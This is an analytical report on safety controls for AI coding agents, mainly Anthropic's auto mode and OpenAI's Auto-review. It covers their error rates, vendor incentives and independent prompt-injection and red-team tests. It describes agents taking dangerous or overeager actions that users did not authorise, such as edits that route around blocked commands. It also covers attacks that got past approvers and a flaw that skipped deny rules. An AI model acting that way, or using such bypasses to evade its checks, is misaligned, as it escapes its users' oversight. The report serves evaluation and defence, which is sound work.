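In OpenAI's snapshot, Auto-review denied seven actions out of 10,000, which suggests that ten is a reasonable order of magnitude. However, some of those denials may have been mistakes, and other dangerous actions may have gone unnoticed.

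The error rates are uncertain too. The false-block and miss rates come from different sets of actions, and the difference between miss rates of 17% and 6.6% is between five and six cases out of 52. The example also treats every miss as equally harmful.

The first stage is not sold on its own, which makes sense because it would block too many harmless actions. At its false-block rate, an agent doing nothing wrong would reach auto mode's limit of 20 blocks in a session after about 235 reviewed actions, compared with about 5,000 with both stages.

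The model's most serious omission is that people can turn a control off. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips all permission checks, and 62% of users have either used that mode or told Claude Code not to ask again about a shell command. Trębacz and colleagues similarly describe Codex users who respond to frequent prompts by switching to full access or writing very broad allow rules.

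A stricter setting could lose its benefit if even a small share of use moved away from auto mode. In the example, the stricter setting lets through 0.66 dangerous actions out of 10, and the looser one lets through 1.70. If the extra blocks led 11% of use to move from auto mode to no control at all, as many dangerous actions would get through with the stricter setting as with the looser one. If those users went back to manual prompts instead, and approved dangerous commands as readily as Anthropic's paid testers did, it would take a shift of about 13%.

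But a vendor can defend almost any loosening of its controls this way, and usually only the vendor has the data on how many people would otherwise switch them off. Anthropic could make the argument much stronger by publishing how often users leave auto mode after a needless block.

### Why the vendor may bear too little of the harm

George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) is the classic account of markets in which sellers know more than buyers. In its example, the quality of used cars is spread evenly from 0 to 2, and buyers value each car at one and a half times what its owner does. Every car should therefore sell, but buyers can't tell the cars apart. At a price of 1, only people whose cars are worth 1 or less to them will sell, so the average car on offer has a quality of 0.5. That car is worth 0.75 to a buyer, so nobody will pay 1. The same thing happens at every other price,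 and no cars are sold.

Customers can't easily see a coding agent's miss rate. On an ordinary day, when the agent attempts nothing dangerous, an approver that would miss 17% of dangerous actions looks the same as one that would miss 7%. But customers do notice the false-block rate, because an approver that stops one harmless action in 12 is easy to tell from one that stops one in 250. A customer who compares two products by trying them out would therefore tend to prefer the looser one. In the model, this keeps *k* high and *s* low.

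Customers can react strongly to a safety measure when they can see its drawbacks, as a dispute over data retention shows. In June 2026, Anthropic announced that it would keep all customer data from its most powerful models, Mythos and Fable, for 30 days to help it detect new kinds of cyberattack. It acknowledged that the policy would be unpopular and posed "real risks to our business success" (Metz, *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*). Customers objected, and OpenAI offers eligible customers a version with no retention. The newsletter thezvi mentions the retention rule among several reasons for Anthropic's difficulties in the third quarter.

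In November, Anthropic changed the system so that businesses could hold the data on their own cloud services (Bonifacic, 2026, *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*). It kept the 30-day period, and its software still scans the stored data for signs of attack. Anthropic adopted the rule expecting to lose business, which counts against a purely financial view of the company. But the case also shows the pressure on a vendor when its customers bear the burden of a precaution and much of the benefit goes to other people, here the possible victims of hackers.

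Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, argued in *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001) that security often fails because the people who could protect a system aren't the ones who suffer when it breaks. One of his examples was the cash machine. In the United States, a bank that disputed a customer's claim of fraud had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was nearly impossible. Banks in those countries grew careless and eventually suffered waves of fraud. American banks had much less of it, even though they spent less on security, because they spent the money more effectively. The technology was similar, and what differed was the banks' share of the loss. (Legal duties can raise *s* for AI vendors in the same way.)

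Anderson also explained why software companies neglect security. Software costs a lot to write and almost nothing to copy, people want to use what others use, and switching is expensive. The first company to win a large share of the market tends to keep it, so it is rational for companies to ship early and fix security later. A company trying to attract other developers to its platform also has a reason to avoid security features that make their work harder.

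Only some of this applies to coding agents. Vendors are racing one another, and developers dislike controls that get in their way. But running a model costs money each time, unlike copying a program, and customers don't seem to be locked in. The Morningstar analyst describes Anthropic's revenue as repeatable but not necessarily contractual. Easy switching weakens Anderson's argument that a company can win the market first and repair its product later. It also lets customers leave quickly if they lose patience with needless blocks.

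### Can safety sell?

The best counterargument is that customers delegate more work to an agent they trust, so stronger controls can increase use. A vendor that earns from use would then have a reason to make its controls strong.

Nuro's experience supports this. Its engineers hated approving permission prompts, but its security and legal staff considered it too dangerous to skip permissions. One engineer, Kai Zhou, had started building a hook that sent each pending action to a small model, which approved the routine ones, about 90% of the total, and passed anything sensitive to a person. Zhou dropped the project when auto mode came out, and Nuro now runs agents overnight. If auto mode had approved everything, Nuro would presumably have refused to use it, and Anthropic would have sold Nuro fewer tokens.

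Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the payroll company Gusto, similarly wanted the speed of skipping permissions without the exposure to prompt injection. Kunsman still checks each action by hand when working on live infrastructure, so both the trust and the extra use are limited. Anthropic chose these customers for a promotional article, so their accounts don't show how common such cases are, but they do show that some buyers will pay for less interruption only if a credible control comes with it.

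In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981), Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler use a related argument about reputation to explain why companies keep promises that no court enforces. A company that secretly lowers its quality saves money now but loses the profit on what its customers would have bought later. It keeps its quality up as long as those future profits are worth more than the saving. This works only if the price is far enough above cost to make future sales worth protecting, and if customers find out when quality has fallen.

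Anthropic has a lot of future business to protect. Reuters reports that two customers each supplied 12% of its revenue in 2025, and that many of its largest customers have no long-term contract and could reduce or stop their spending. Anthropic warns investors in its IPO prospectus that failing to manage AI safety could harm its brand and business. The warning is weak evidence of how the company makes decisions, because companies going public commonly list a wide range of risks, as the University of Florida's Jay Ritter notes in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

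Klein and Leffler's argument also requires a company that values future sales, because one about to run out of cash has little reason to protect sales it may never make. Anthropic's fixed bills could leave it short of cash if growth slowed. That seems distant for now, because the company held about $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026).

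Reputation can be added to the model as part of *s*, but its effect depends strongly on how likely the customer is to notice the harm, blame the vendor and leave. As an invented example, suppose that the vendor directly bears a tenth of each harm and expects $200,000 of future profit from a customer, and that a missed action does $100,000 of damage. If there is a 45% chance that the vendor loses the customer this way, its expected extra loss is $90,000, which raises its total share from 0.1 to 1. Its interests then match society's if *k* is also 1. If the chance is only 5%, the expected extra loss is $10,000 and the share rises only to 0.2.

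Even when everyone sees a very large harm, the vendor may bear only a small share of it. If the damage is $10 million and the customer is certain to leave, the vendor loses $200,000 of future profit, which adds only 0.02 to its share of the damage. Publicity may also drive away other customers, which could be a large loss for a company with Anthropic's sales. But the harm can still exceed all the future business the vendor has to lose.

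The customers in Anthropic's article mostly judged auto mode's safety by the blocks they saw. Kunsman said that when auto mode intervened, its reasons made sense. Gusto found that about 10% of its sessions included a denial, which Vorwerck treats as evidence that the classifier is having a real effect. Both observations suggest that auto mode's blocks are sensible, but they don't show how many dangerous actions it let through, so a control with a high miss rate could have earned the same praise.

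Customers usually run too few actions to learn the miss rate from their own experience. If one action in every 1,000 is dangerous, a team that runs 1,000 actions has an 83% chance of seeing no misses under the looser setting and a 93% chance under the stricter one. After 10,000 actions, ten of them dangerous, the chances are about 16% and 51%. A clean record is some evidence that a control is good, but many teams with the looser setting would have one too. In practice the evidence is even weaker, because a team won't notice every miss.

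Large customers can do better. Garner Health runs Claude Code for 550 employees, and its platform engineering manager, Evan Magnussen, attributes the company's confidence partly to its telemetry, the automatic records of what its agents do. A company like that can search its records for dangerous actions that nobody noticed at the time, or test the control on planted ones. If enough large customers did this and moved their spending accordingly, smaller customers would benefit without doing any tests.

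The argument that safer products sell better is weakest for harms to people who aren't customers. If an agent leaks a hospital's patient records, the patients are harmed but can't cancel the hospital's subscription. The hospital may leave the vendor, but only if it learns of the leak and is harmed by it too.

A vendor has more reason to stop misuse when it is the victim. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, which adds that they probably included rival laboratories training their models on Claude's answers. That would be roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion of the $33 billion that Anthropic earned in the first nine months of the year. Stopping those customers would cost Anthropic their fees, but it would also keep competitors from copying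 its product. The vendor in the hospital example has no similar stake in protecting patients, who have to rely on its conscience, the hospital's vigilance or the law.

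## Do the companies' safety figures hold up when outsiders test the same features?

Outside tests have found much higher failure rates than Anthropic and OpenAI published, but most of those tests used different tasks. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that auto mode missed 17% of the dangerous actions in a small set of real cases. In April, researchers gave Claude Code deliberately ambiguous instructions and measured a miss rate of 81%. Both figures can be correct because the tasks differed. The companies' figures mostly seem to describe their own tests accurately, but they are a poor guide to how the same control will perform on other work.

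### Paid testers against auto mode

Anthropic's main evidence for changing the default in August was its experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. Auto mode caught 89% of the same commands. A research firm recruited the testers for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The firm recorded whether the tester approved it, and nothing dangerous ran either way.

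Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers blocked only six that auto mode allowed. Requiring the tester's approval as well would therefore have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. The share that testers blocked also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

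With so many testers, the margin of error on the 13.6% is only about two percentage points either way. A bigger concern is that the testers weren't working on their own projects and would have lost nothing if a database had been deleted, so they had less reason to read the prompt than a developer working on a live system. However, people often take more care when they know they are being evaluated. The experiment is good evidence that people approve clearly dangerous commands far too readily, but the miss rate for developers at work could be well below the testers' 86%.

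The 89% figure for auto mode has a different weakness. Anthropic's article doesn't give the number of different commands in the experiment. If the testers saw variations on 20 commands, the figure would describe auto mode's performance on about 20 problems, and the large number of testers would make it little more reliable.

Anthropic also chose to compare auto mode with a person who has to answer a long series of prompts. That was the fair comparison for deciding whether to replace the old default, but Anthropic didn't test a sandbox, or a person who sees only the few actions that look risky. That person might do much better, since Claude Code users reject 39% of Claude's plans, compared with 3% of permission prompts. People reject plans for many reasons besides safety, so the 39% isn't a detection rate, but it does suggest that users do read the requests they see less often.

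### Flagged sessions

In its second study, Anthropic used real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that allow it to use their data. An AI model graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database. Harm of severity 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions.

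Both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on which sessions the safety systems flag. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, 63 of which involved serious harm, and the systems flagged all 63. If they flagged 1,000 manual sessions overall, the manual rate would be 6.3%. If they flagged 2,625 auto mode sessions, perhaps because blocked attempts also trigger flags, the auto mode rate would be 2.4%. Auto mode would then look more than twice as safe, even though both modes had the same number of harmful sessions. Anthropic could rule this out by publishing the number of harmful sessions, flagged or not, per 1,000 sessions in each mode.

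The two groups of users also differed. Auto mode was still optional, and Anthropic advised people to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems, so the manual sessions may have included more work where serious damage was possible. But auto mode sessions probably ran longer, which would have given the agent more chances to do harm and made auto mode look worse.

The grading may also have skewed the comparison. A user who reads a prompt and knowingly approves a deletion has authorised it, but a grader looking for an explicit request might still count it as unrequested, which would inflate the rate for manual sessions only. Anthropic doesn't name the grading model or report how often people agreed with its grades. The study gives some support to the claim that auto mode does less harm than manual approval, but its estimate of the difference is not reliable.

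### Apollo Research's attacks

Anthropic also worked with Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI models, on a two-week pilot. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and showed Anthropic a set that had succeeded. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo tested it again, adding attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Across both sets of attacks, the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

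The unseen attacks are the better test, because Anthropic could have fixed the others one by one. On the unseen attacks, auto mode caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. If its miss rate on this set had also started at 12%, it would have fallen to just under 8%, with 6% from attacks it still missed and about 1.8% from new misses. Most of the improvement therefore seems to carry over to new attacks of the same general kind.

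But Anthropic did not publish false-block rates for before and after the change. Without them, readers can't tell whether the classifier got better at recognising attacks or blocked more of everything. Anthropic does warn against reading the 7% as a miss rate for real use, because the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted.

Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) confirms that Anthropic implemented the recommendations, but it contains no miss rates, so the evidence for the improvement is Anthropic's own account. Among other problems, Apollo says makers of such controls still need to think through what counts as a user's authorisation. Most of the misses that Anthropic examined in March also stemmed from that problem.

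### No successes in 720 attacks

Anthropic cites prompt injection tests that it commissioned from Trajectory Labs. The firm used 72 scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen and ran each one ten times against each model. An attack counted as successful if it would have led to irreversible harm in real use, such as leaking sensitive data or committing financial fraud. None of the 720 attempts against each of three Claude models in auto mode succeeded, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review.

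Trajectory Labs also ran the attacks with the approvers switched off. The counts below follow from the published percentages, assuming that Anthropic's average for its "latest models" covers the same three models.

| Product | Attacks that succeeded without the approver | Attacks that succeeded with it |
|---|---|---|
| Codex (one model) | 137 of 720 (19.03%) | 42 of 720 (5.83%) |
| Claude Code (three models) | about 2 of 2,160 (0.09%) | 0 of 2,160 |

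Claude resisted nearly all of these attacks without auto mode, which left very few for auto mode to block. The test therefore provides almost no evidence about auto mode, though it is good evidence that the Claude models were harder to hijack than GPT-5.6 Sol. Codex's protections made a much larger measured difference than auto mode did, cutting successful attacks by about 70%. Some of that reduction came from the sandbox, which Codex's Full Access mode also removes.

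Anthropic acknowledges that the results should be read as measuring the underlying model, yet it presents them under a heading about how auto mode reduces the risk of prompt injection. Another of its tests supports that heading slightly better. The Decoder reports that, in Anthropic's own documentation, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, and that this held only with auto mode on.

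The comparison between the companies was fair in some respects. Both products used the same browser connection, which Trajectory Labs built, and the firm left out the safeguards in each company's own browser extension. It had optimised the attacks against an older Claude model that wasn't in the test, so they were new to every model tested. But the firm didn't adapt the attacks to each model, as a real attacker probably would. It also ran GPT-5.6 Sol at its maximum reasoning effort and the Claude models at least one step below theirs, and it isn't obvious which company that favoured.

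The test used the versions available on 17 July. When Anthropic published the results on 7 August, it noted that OpenAI had since released a new version of Auto-review, which could change them. *Cyber-Capable Models and the Evaluation Containment Problem* (Vaughan, 2026) records a 5 August release that gave Auto-review safer defaults for models with strong hacking abilities, so the comparison was already out of date for Codex when it was published.

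### How much a small sample can show

Zero successes in 720 attempts suggests that the true success rate is at most about 0.4%, but not necessarily zero. If each attempt independently has a probability *p* of succeeding, the chance of seeing no successes in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 720 attempts, this chance drops below 5% once *p* is above about 0.4%.

But the 720 attempts were ten runs each of 72 scenarios. An agent that sees through a scenario once will probably see through it again, so the later runs add less information than new scenarios would. If they add none, the effective sample size is 72 and the ceiling rises to about 4%. The right figure is probably between the original ceiling and this one.

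*Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) relays results from another benchmark, in which attackers beat Opus 5 in 0.2% of cases with one attempt and 2.0% within 15. Fifteen independent attempts at 0.2% each would succeed about 3% of the time, so repeated attempts seem to overlap only partly. On the same benchmark, attackers beat GPT-5.6 Sol in 20.0% of cases within 15 attempts. Like Trajectory Labs' results, these figures show Anthropic's model to be more resistant, though some attacks on it still succeeded.

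The 42-to-none result in the Trajectory Labs test is also weaker evidence of a difference between the two companies than it appears, because the 42 successes may have come from as few as five scenarios, with ten runs each. If so, two equally resistant products would produce a split as lopsided as five to none about one time in 16. If the successes came from more scenarios, luck is a much less likely explanation. This test and the second benchmark together are fairly strong evidence of a real difference between the models.

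Anthropic's March figure, by contrast, comes from realistic cases but very few of them. The 11% miss rate on the testers' commands falls inside the March figure's 95% interval of roughly 9% to 30%, and the two tests used different cases, so the figures don't show whether auto mode improved between March and August.

These intervals describe how much the result might change with another sample of similar cases. They don't cover new kinds of attack, which an attacker is free to try.

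### OpenAI's synthetic cases

OpenAI tested Auto-review on synthetic cases because its internal traffic contains too few dangerous actions. Auto-review denied 90.3% of "overeager" actions, in which an agent goes further than its user intended by transferring data, weakening security or doing something irreversible. It also denied 99.3% of actions that resulted from prompt injection.

The second figure covers only three kinds of attack: running an attacker's code, stealing secrets and uploading data to an outside destination. In a footnote, Trębacz and colleagues report that it falls to 90.2% when they include destructive deletions and data tampering, which raises the miss rate from 0.7% to 9.8%. They explain that Auto-review mostly allowed the extra cases because they weren't serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed with it. They may well be right, but this means that OpenAI's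 staff decided which of the product's apparent errors were real.

OpenAI also reports that Auto-review scored 96.1% on the hard version of MonitoringBench, a benchmark for systems that monitor agents. Auto-review passed a case if it would have rejected any action in the session, even if it rejected a harmless step and missed the dangerous one. Apollo Research also used MonitoringBench to test auto mode, but Anthropic's article gives only a combined miss rate for all of Apollo's attacks. A separate MonitoringBench score for auto mode, counted the same way, would let outsiders compare the two products directly.

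OpenAI's post doesn't give the number of synthetic cases, so outsiders can't calculate how precise the percentages are. The post does include something close to a false-block rate. In OpenAI's test on real requests that users had approved, Auto-review approved 99.1%. If the users were right, it wrongly blocked about 0.9%.

The Trajectory Labs test suggests that OpenAI's injection figures are too optimistic for some kinds of work. If Auto-review had stopped 99.3% of the 137 attacks that succeeded in Full Access mode, about one would have got through. At 90.2%, about 13 would have. In the test, 42 did. Auto-review checks only requests to leave the sandbox, and some harmful browser actions may not have produced one. GPT-5.6 Sol also did worse on tasks that involved operating a browser through screenshots, which OpenAI's cases may not have included. A competitor commissioned the test, but that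 alone doesn't make it wrong.

OpenAI warns users not to treat Auto-review as a security guarantee, and says it doesn't expect systems of this type to provide firm ones. It lists stronger attacks, more realistic tests and more thorough human testing as work still to do.

### When the user's request is ambiguous

The first independent evaluation of auto mode appeared in early April 2026, soon after its launch. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, wrote 128 requests for routine maintenance such as deleting branches, cancelling jobs and clearing out old files. The user's aim was always clear, but the requests left open exactly what the agent should act on, how much it could affect or how risky the action was. Claude Code attempted 253 actions that would change something. The published rates imply these counts:

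| | Dangerous actions | Let through | Miss rate | Harmless actions | Blocked | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier checked them | 91 | 64 | 70.3% | 69 | 22 | 31.9% |
| Classifier never saw them | 51 | 51 | 100% | 42 | 0 | 0% |
| All actions | 142 | 115 | 81.0% | 111 | 22 | 19.8% |

Anthropic's 17% describes the classifier, so it should be compared with the 70.3% figure. Ji and colleagues don't regard their result as contradicting Anthropic's. They attribute the difference to the workload, because Anthropic's cases came from ordinary work at the company and they designed theirs to be difficult. Users who usually give precise instructions should expect a figure closer to Anthropic's. The 70.3% is more of a concern for users who give vague instructions, such as "clean this up", and leave the work unsupervised.

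The classifier blocked about 30% of the dangerous actions it checked and about 32% of the harmless ones, so its decisions did not separate the two. If the vendor had simply made it too lenient, it would have missed many dangerous actions but rarely blocked harmless ones. Instead, it seems to have been unable to tell what the user had authorised. Making it stricter would probably have blocked many more harmless actions along with the dangerous ones.

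The classifier never saw 51 of the dangerous actions because they were edits to files inside the project folder, which Anthropic decided not to check. When the usual command for a task wasn't available, the agent often got the same result by editing a file that recorded the state of the system. The miss rate was highest in tasks that involved clearing out old files, where 92.9% of dangerous actions got through.

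Anthropic's argument that users can inspect such edits afterwards is reasonable for source code, which usually does nothing until someone runs it. It's much weaker for a file that controls a running system, because the damage may be done before anyone looks.

If the classifier had checked all 51 edits and caught the same share of them as of the actions it did check, its overall miss rate would have been 70.3% instead of 81.0%. If it had caught all the edits, it would still have missed 64 of the 142 dangerous actions, or 45%. Most of the failures therefore came from the classifier's judgement on difficult requests, though the vendor could have prevented some by checking more kinds of action.

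The test has its own limits. Its environment lacked some commands that a real company would probably have, which may have made the agent edit files more often than usual. The actions were also labelled dangerous or harmless by an AI model. According to *Approval Laundering* (2026), a human annotator agreed with the model on 44 of 50 sampled actions. That disagreement is too small to explain the result, because even if 12% of the "dangerous" actions were really harmless, and all of them were among the misses, the overall miss rate would fall only to about 78%.

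A more important limit is that Ji and colleagues tested the first public version, and Anthropic has since changed both the classifier and its rules. Anthropic's August article doesn't include a rerun of the 128 requests, which would have shown how much those changes helped with ambiguity.

### A benchmark across six tools

Testing several vendors' products on the same tasks should make them easier to compare. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) reports 2,500 trials of six coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex. Each agent received a legitimate programming task in a project where misleading documents or tools encouraged harmful extra steps. The researchers then checked separately whether the agent had completed its task and whether the attack had succeeded.

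One of their experiments compared each tool with "auto-approve" on and off, but neither setting tested auto mode or Auto-review. With auto-approve on, nothing checked the agent's actions. With it off, Qwen3.8-27B, a separate model that the researchers supplied, answered each tool's permission requests. They also ran every tool on the same underlying model, GLM-5.2, so the results don't cover the vendors' own models or approvers.

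| Tool | Attacks that succeeded with no approver | Attacks that succeeded with the researchers' approver | Task checks passed with the researchers' approver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 96.7% | 81.7% | 95.4% |
| Claude Code | 100% | 43.3% | 94.6% |
| gptme | 100% | 45.0% | 66.9% |
| Gemini CLI | 100% | 3.3% | 94.6% |
| GitHub Copilot | 86.7% | 1.7% | 60.8% |
| Qwen Code | 90.0% | 0% | 50.0% |

The same agent model and approver let through 82% of attacks in Codex and 3% in Gemini CLI, Google's tool. The most likely explanation is that the tools differ in which actions they submit for approval. An approver can't block an action that isn't submitted to it, which was also part of the problem in the test by Ji and colleagues. Of the three tools with the fewest successful attacks, Copilot and Qwen Code failed many of the checks on their legitimate work, but Gemini CLI passed nearly as many as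 Codex.

The table doesn't rank the products as people use them, because each percentage in its two attack columns comes from just two tasks, with six checks repeated ten times. Two different tasks could have produced a different order. A tool that does badly in one experiment can also do well in another. Zhu and colleagues found that restricting the agent to certain folders cut successful attacks in Codex from 100% to zero, while the setting they tested in Claude Code left the rate at 97.5%.

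A survey of 40 coding agents shows how much outsiders can verify. The researchers looked for ten security features in each agent, using documentation and, where available, source code. For closed-source products, they couldn't establish whether a feature existed or what its default was in 69 of 130 cases (53%). For products they classed as open source, the figure was 16%. They could include Claude Code in the open-source group only by using an unofficial copy of its code, recovered from a published software package.

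Outside tests can also fail to measure the actual product if they replace one of its parts. *Shall We Approve?*, for instance, tested auto mode with an OpenAI model as the classifier, so its result for auto mode doesn't describe the version Anthropic's customers get.

### Attacks the vendors' tests didn't include

The day after Anthropic published its August figures, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that he would like to see "more independent confirmation" of the prompt injection results. He accepted that auto mode was better than asking people to approve each action, but noted that it still missed 11% of the testers' dangerous commands. He also doubted that any version could stop an attack hidden in a malicious software package.

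The Hacker News (2026) reported that the AI Now Institute had already published some contrary evidence in July, an attack that got past both auto mode and Auto-review. The attack worked on versions of Claude Code and Codex only slightly older than those Trajectory Labs tested.

In late August, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported getting past Claude Code's auto mode in 60% to 80% of attempts, according to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*. He tried each of three variants five times. He said Anthropic replied that the feature was working as designed and that auto mode relies on a "best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee".

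Samples of five give only a rough estimate of an attack's success rate, since three successes in five attempts are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. A few successes are still enough to prove that an attack can work, although no number of failures would rule out a successful one. Rehberger described the results as representative of a motivated attack but not comprehensive.

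Rehberger's finding doesn't refute Trajectory Labs' result of zero in 720. Willison (2026), who found Rehberger credible, later agreed with a reader that the attack wasn't prompt injection in the usual sense, so it differed in kind from the 72 scenarios. Trajectory Labs could have measured its scenarios perfectly and still learned nothing about this attack. Willison agreed with Rehberger that anyone who might face a deliberate attacker should run the agent in a sandbox.

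### What the companies chose to report

Most of the gaps between the vendors' figures and the outsiders' don't suggest dishonesty. Ambiguous requests and new attacks are harder than the cases that the vendors used, and Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed that their approvers skip some actions. The vendors also published many of the facts that weaken their own claims, which a company determined to mislead would have left out. Anthropic reported how well its models resisted attacks without auto mode, and OpenAI reported the lower injection figure.

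The problem is more in what each company emphasised. OpenAI put 99.3% in its table of results and 90.2% in a footnote. Anthropic credited auto mode with a result that its models had almost achieved without it, and described a test it had commissioned as independent. A careful reader can find both corrections, but someone who reads only the headline figures will think the approver is better than the evidence shows.

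Anthropic concluded that auto mode "matched or outperformed manual review" on every measure it tested. All of those measures concerned harm that the control failed to prevent. They didn't include needless blocks, where a person who knows what they want has an obvious advantage over a classifier. Anthropic knew how to measure needless blocks, since it had published a false-block rate in March. By August it had changed the classifier and was about to make auto mode the default for many more people, who had more reason than the first users to want an updated figure.

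The August article also cites research by "several third parties" but mentions neither the evaluation by Ji and colleagues nor the AI Now Institute's attack, though both were already public. Anthropic may have considered the evaluation outdated because it tested the launch version, but it could have said so or repeated the test. The only outside results in the article come from firms that Anthropic had chosen to work with, and all are favourable.

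Anthropic has also described the same feature very differently to different audiences. At a conference before the August article, Cat Wu, who works on Claude Code, told Willison that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack". Wu then made the narrower claim that the main risks were far lower than with an average human reviewer. The article said that auto mode "does not eliminate risk", which is consistent with what Anthropic reportedly told Rehberger. The written warnings were accurate, but a customer who heard only the conference remark would have had little reason to add a sandbox.

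## Has commercial interest been shown to weaken a safety control?

No public case proves that a vendor knowingly weakened a coding agent's safety controls to make more money. Some controls have turned out weaker than users had reason to expect, and in several cases the vendor stood to gain, but there is usually no record of why the vendor made the choice. The clearest documented case of competition overriding a safety measure concerns Anthropic's company-wide safety policy, not a control inside Claude Code.

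### What would count as proof

A convincing case would need three pieces of evidence:

1. A record of the reason for the decision, such as an internal message, a ticket or a comment in the code.
2. A safer option that the company could have used and turned down.
3. A commercial gain from turning it down.

Showing that commercial interest weakened a safety control requires a record of why the company chose that control, a safer option it could have chosen, and a commercial gain from the weaker one. Without the record, outsiders can only guess at the motive. If there was no safer option, the company may have done the best it could. If the weaker control earned the company nothing extra, the most likely explanation is a mistake.

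This standard is hard to meet, because companies seldom write down that they chose revenue over safety, and outsiders seldom see the document when they do. A charge that doesn't meet it is unproven but may still be true. Someone accusing a company of putting revenue ahead of its users' safety needs this much evidence, but a customer deciding how far to trust a control can rely on less.

### The deny rules that stopped working

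On 31 March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published a file that let outsiders reconstruct Claude Code's source code, according to SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability in Claude Code Emerges Days After Source Leak* (2026). Within days, a security company found a flaw in how the product applied users' deny rules.

Adversa AI's *Critical Claude Code vulnerability* reports that Claude Code stopped checking the parts of unusually long commands against the user's deny rules and instead asked the user to approve the whole command. Someone who had forbidden an action could therefore be asked to approve it, with no sign that a rule applied. In an automated job set up to accept such requests, the action would run. Users reasonably treat deny rules as absolute, so they aren't covered by the defence Anthropic gave Johann Rehberger for auto mode, that it is only a "best-effort classifier".

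The internal ticket that Adversa cites describes the interface freezing while Claude Code analysed every part of a long command. This suggests that Anthropic's engineers limited the analysis to prevent freezing, although Adversa blames the cost of tokens in its headline. A comment in the code describes asking the user as a "safe default", on the grounds that legitimate commands don't get that long. This was a sensible assumption about commands that people type, but an agent following planted instructions can write much longer ones. Skipping the deny rules would also have saved few tokens, if any, because checking them is what Adversa calls "cheap string matching", which doesn't need an AI model.

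The case therefore only partly meets the first test. A record exists, but the reason recorded is speed, and the record suggests the engineers thought their solution was safe.

On the second test, a safer option existed, but it isn't clear that anyone rejected it. The leaked code contained a newer program for reading commands that did check deny rules first, but Anthropic hadn't enabled it in the public version. Adversa calls this "indefensible". The leak doesn't explain the delay, though, and software companies often keep a replacement switched off until they have finished testing it.

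The charge is weakest on the third test. Anthropic benefited when its product stopped freezing, but it could have fixed the freezing and kept the deny rules working. Adversa's preferred fix would do this by checking the rules first and limiting only the slower analysis. Leaving the gap open brought Anthropic almost no benefit, so an oversight is the best explanation. Adversa partly accepts this, saying later in the same article that the flaw "is not negligence" and calling the change "a reasonable performance fix".

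Adversa has a commercial interest too. It sells security testing for AI systems and concludes in its article that such testing is "not optional". *Claude Code flaw leaves deny rules vulnerable in long workflows* (Salmon, 2026) quotes the heads of Bonfy.AI and Polygraf AI, who both recommend the kind of outside control that their companies offer. The flaw was real, but a company that sells protection against vendors' shortcuts has a reason to describe a mistake as a shortcut.

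Deny rules have also failed where nobody has suggested a cost motive. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25724* (2026) records that Claude Code didn't strictly enforce them when the agent reached a forbidden file through a symbolic link (a shortcut to a file).

Anthropic doesn't appear to have answered Adversa publicly, and the date of the fix is uncertain, though it was most likely between 1 and 10 April. On 4 April, Adversa wrote that Anthropic had "seemingly fixed" the problem in version 2.1.90. Anthropic's changelog entry for 1 April mentions a repair to deny rules, but for PowerShell, a command tool used mainly on Windows, while Adversa's examples used Bash. Between 8 and 10 April, Anthropic released more repairs to its Bash checks, including one for deny rules that had turned into prompts.

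### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

Since January 2026, the California law SB 53 has required large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, that February. Nolan reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (2026) that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' promises, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and therefore the law.

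OpenAI's framework calls for extra safeguards when a model reaches "High" capability in cybersecurity, and GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model the company treated as High. OpenAI added protections against customers misusing the model for hacking. The Midas Project says in its complaint that the framework also required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, for example by deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI released the model without those safeguards.

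OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, calls the framework's wording "ambiguous". OpenAI says it meant to require those safeguards only for a model that also has long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model hadn't shown this ability and that OpenAI was confident it had complied with the law.

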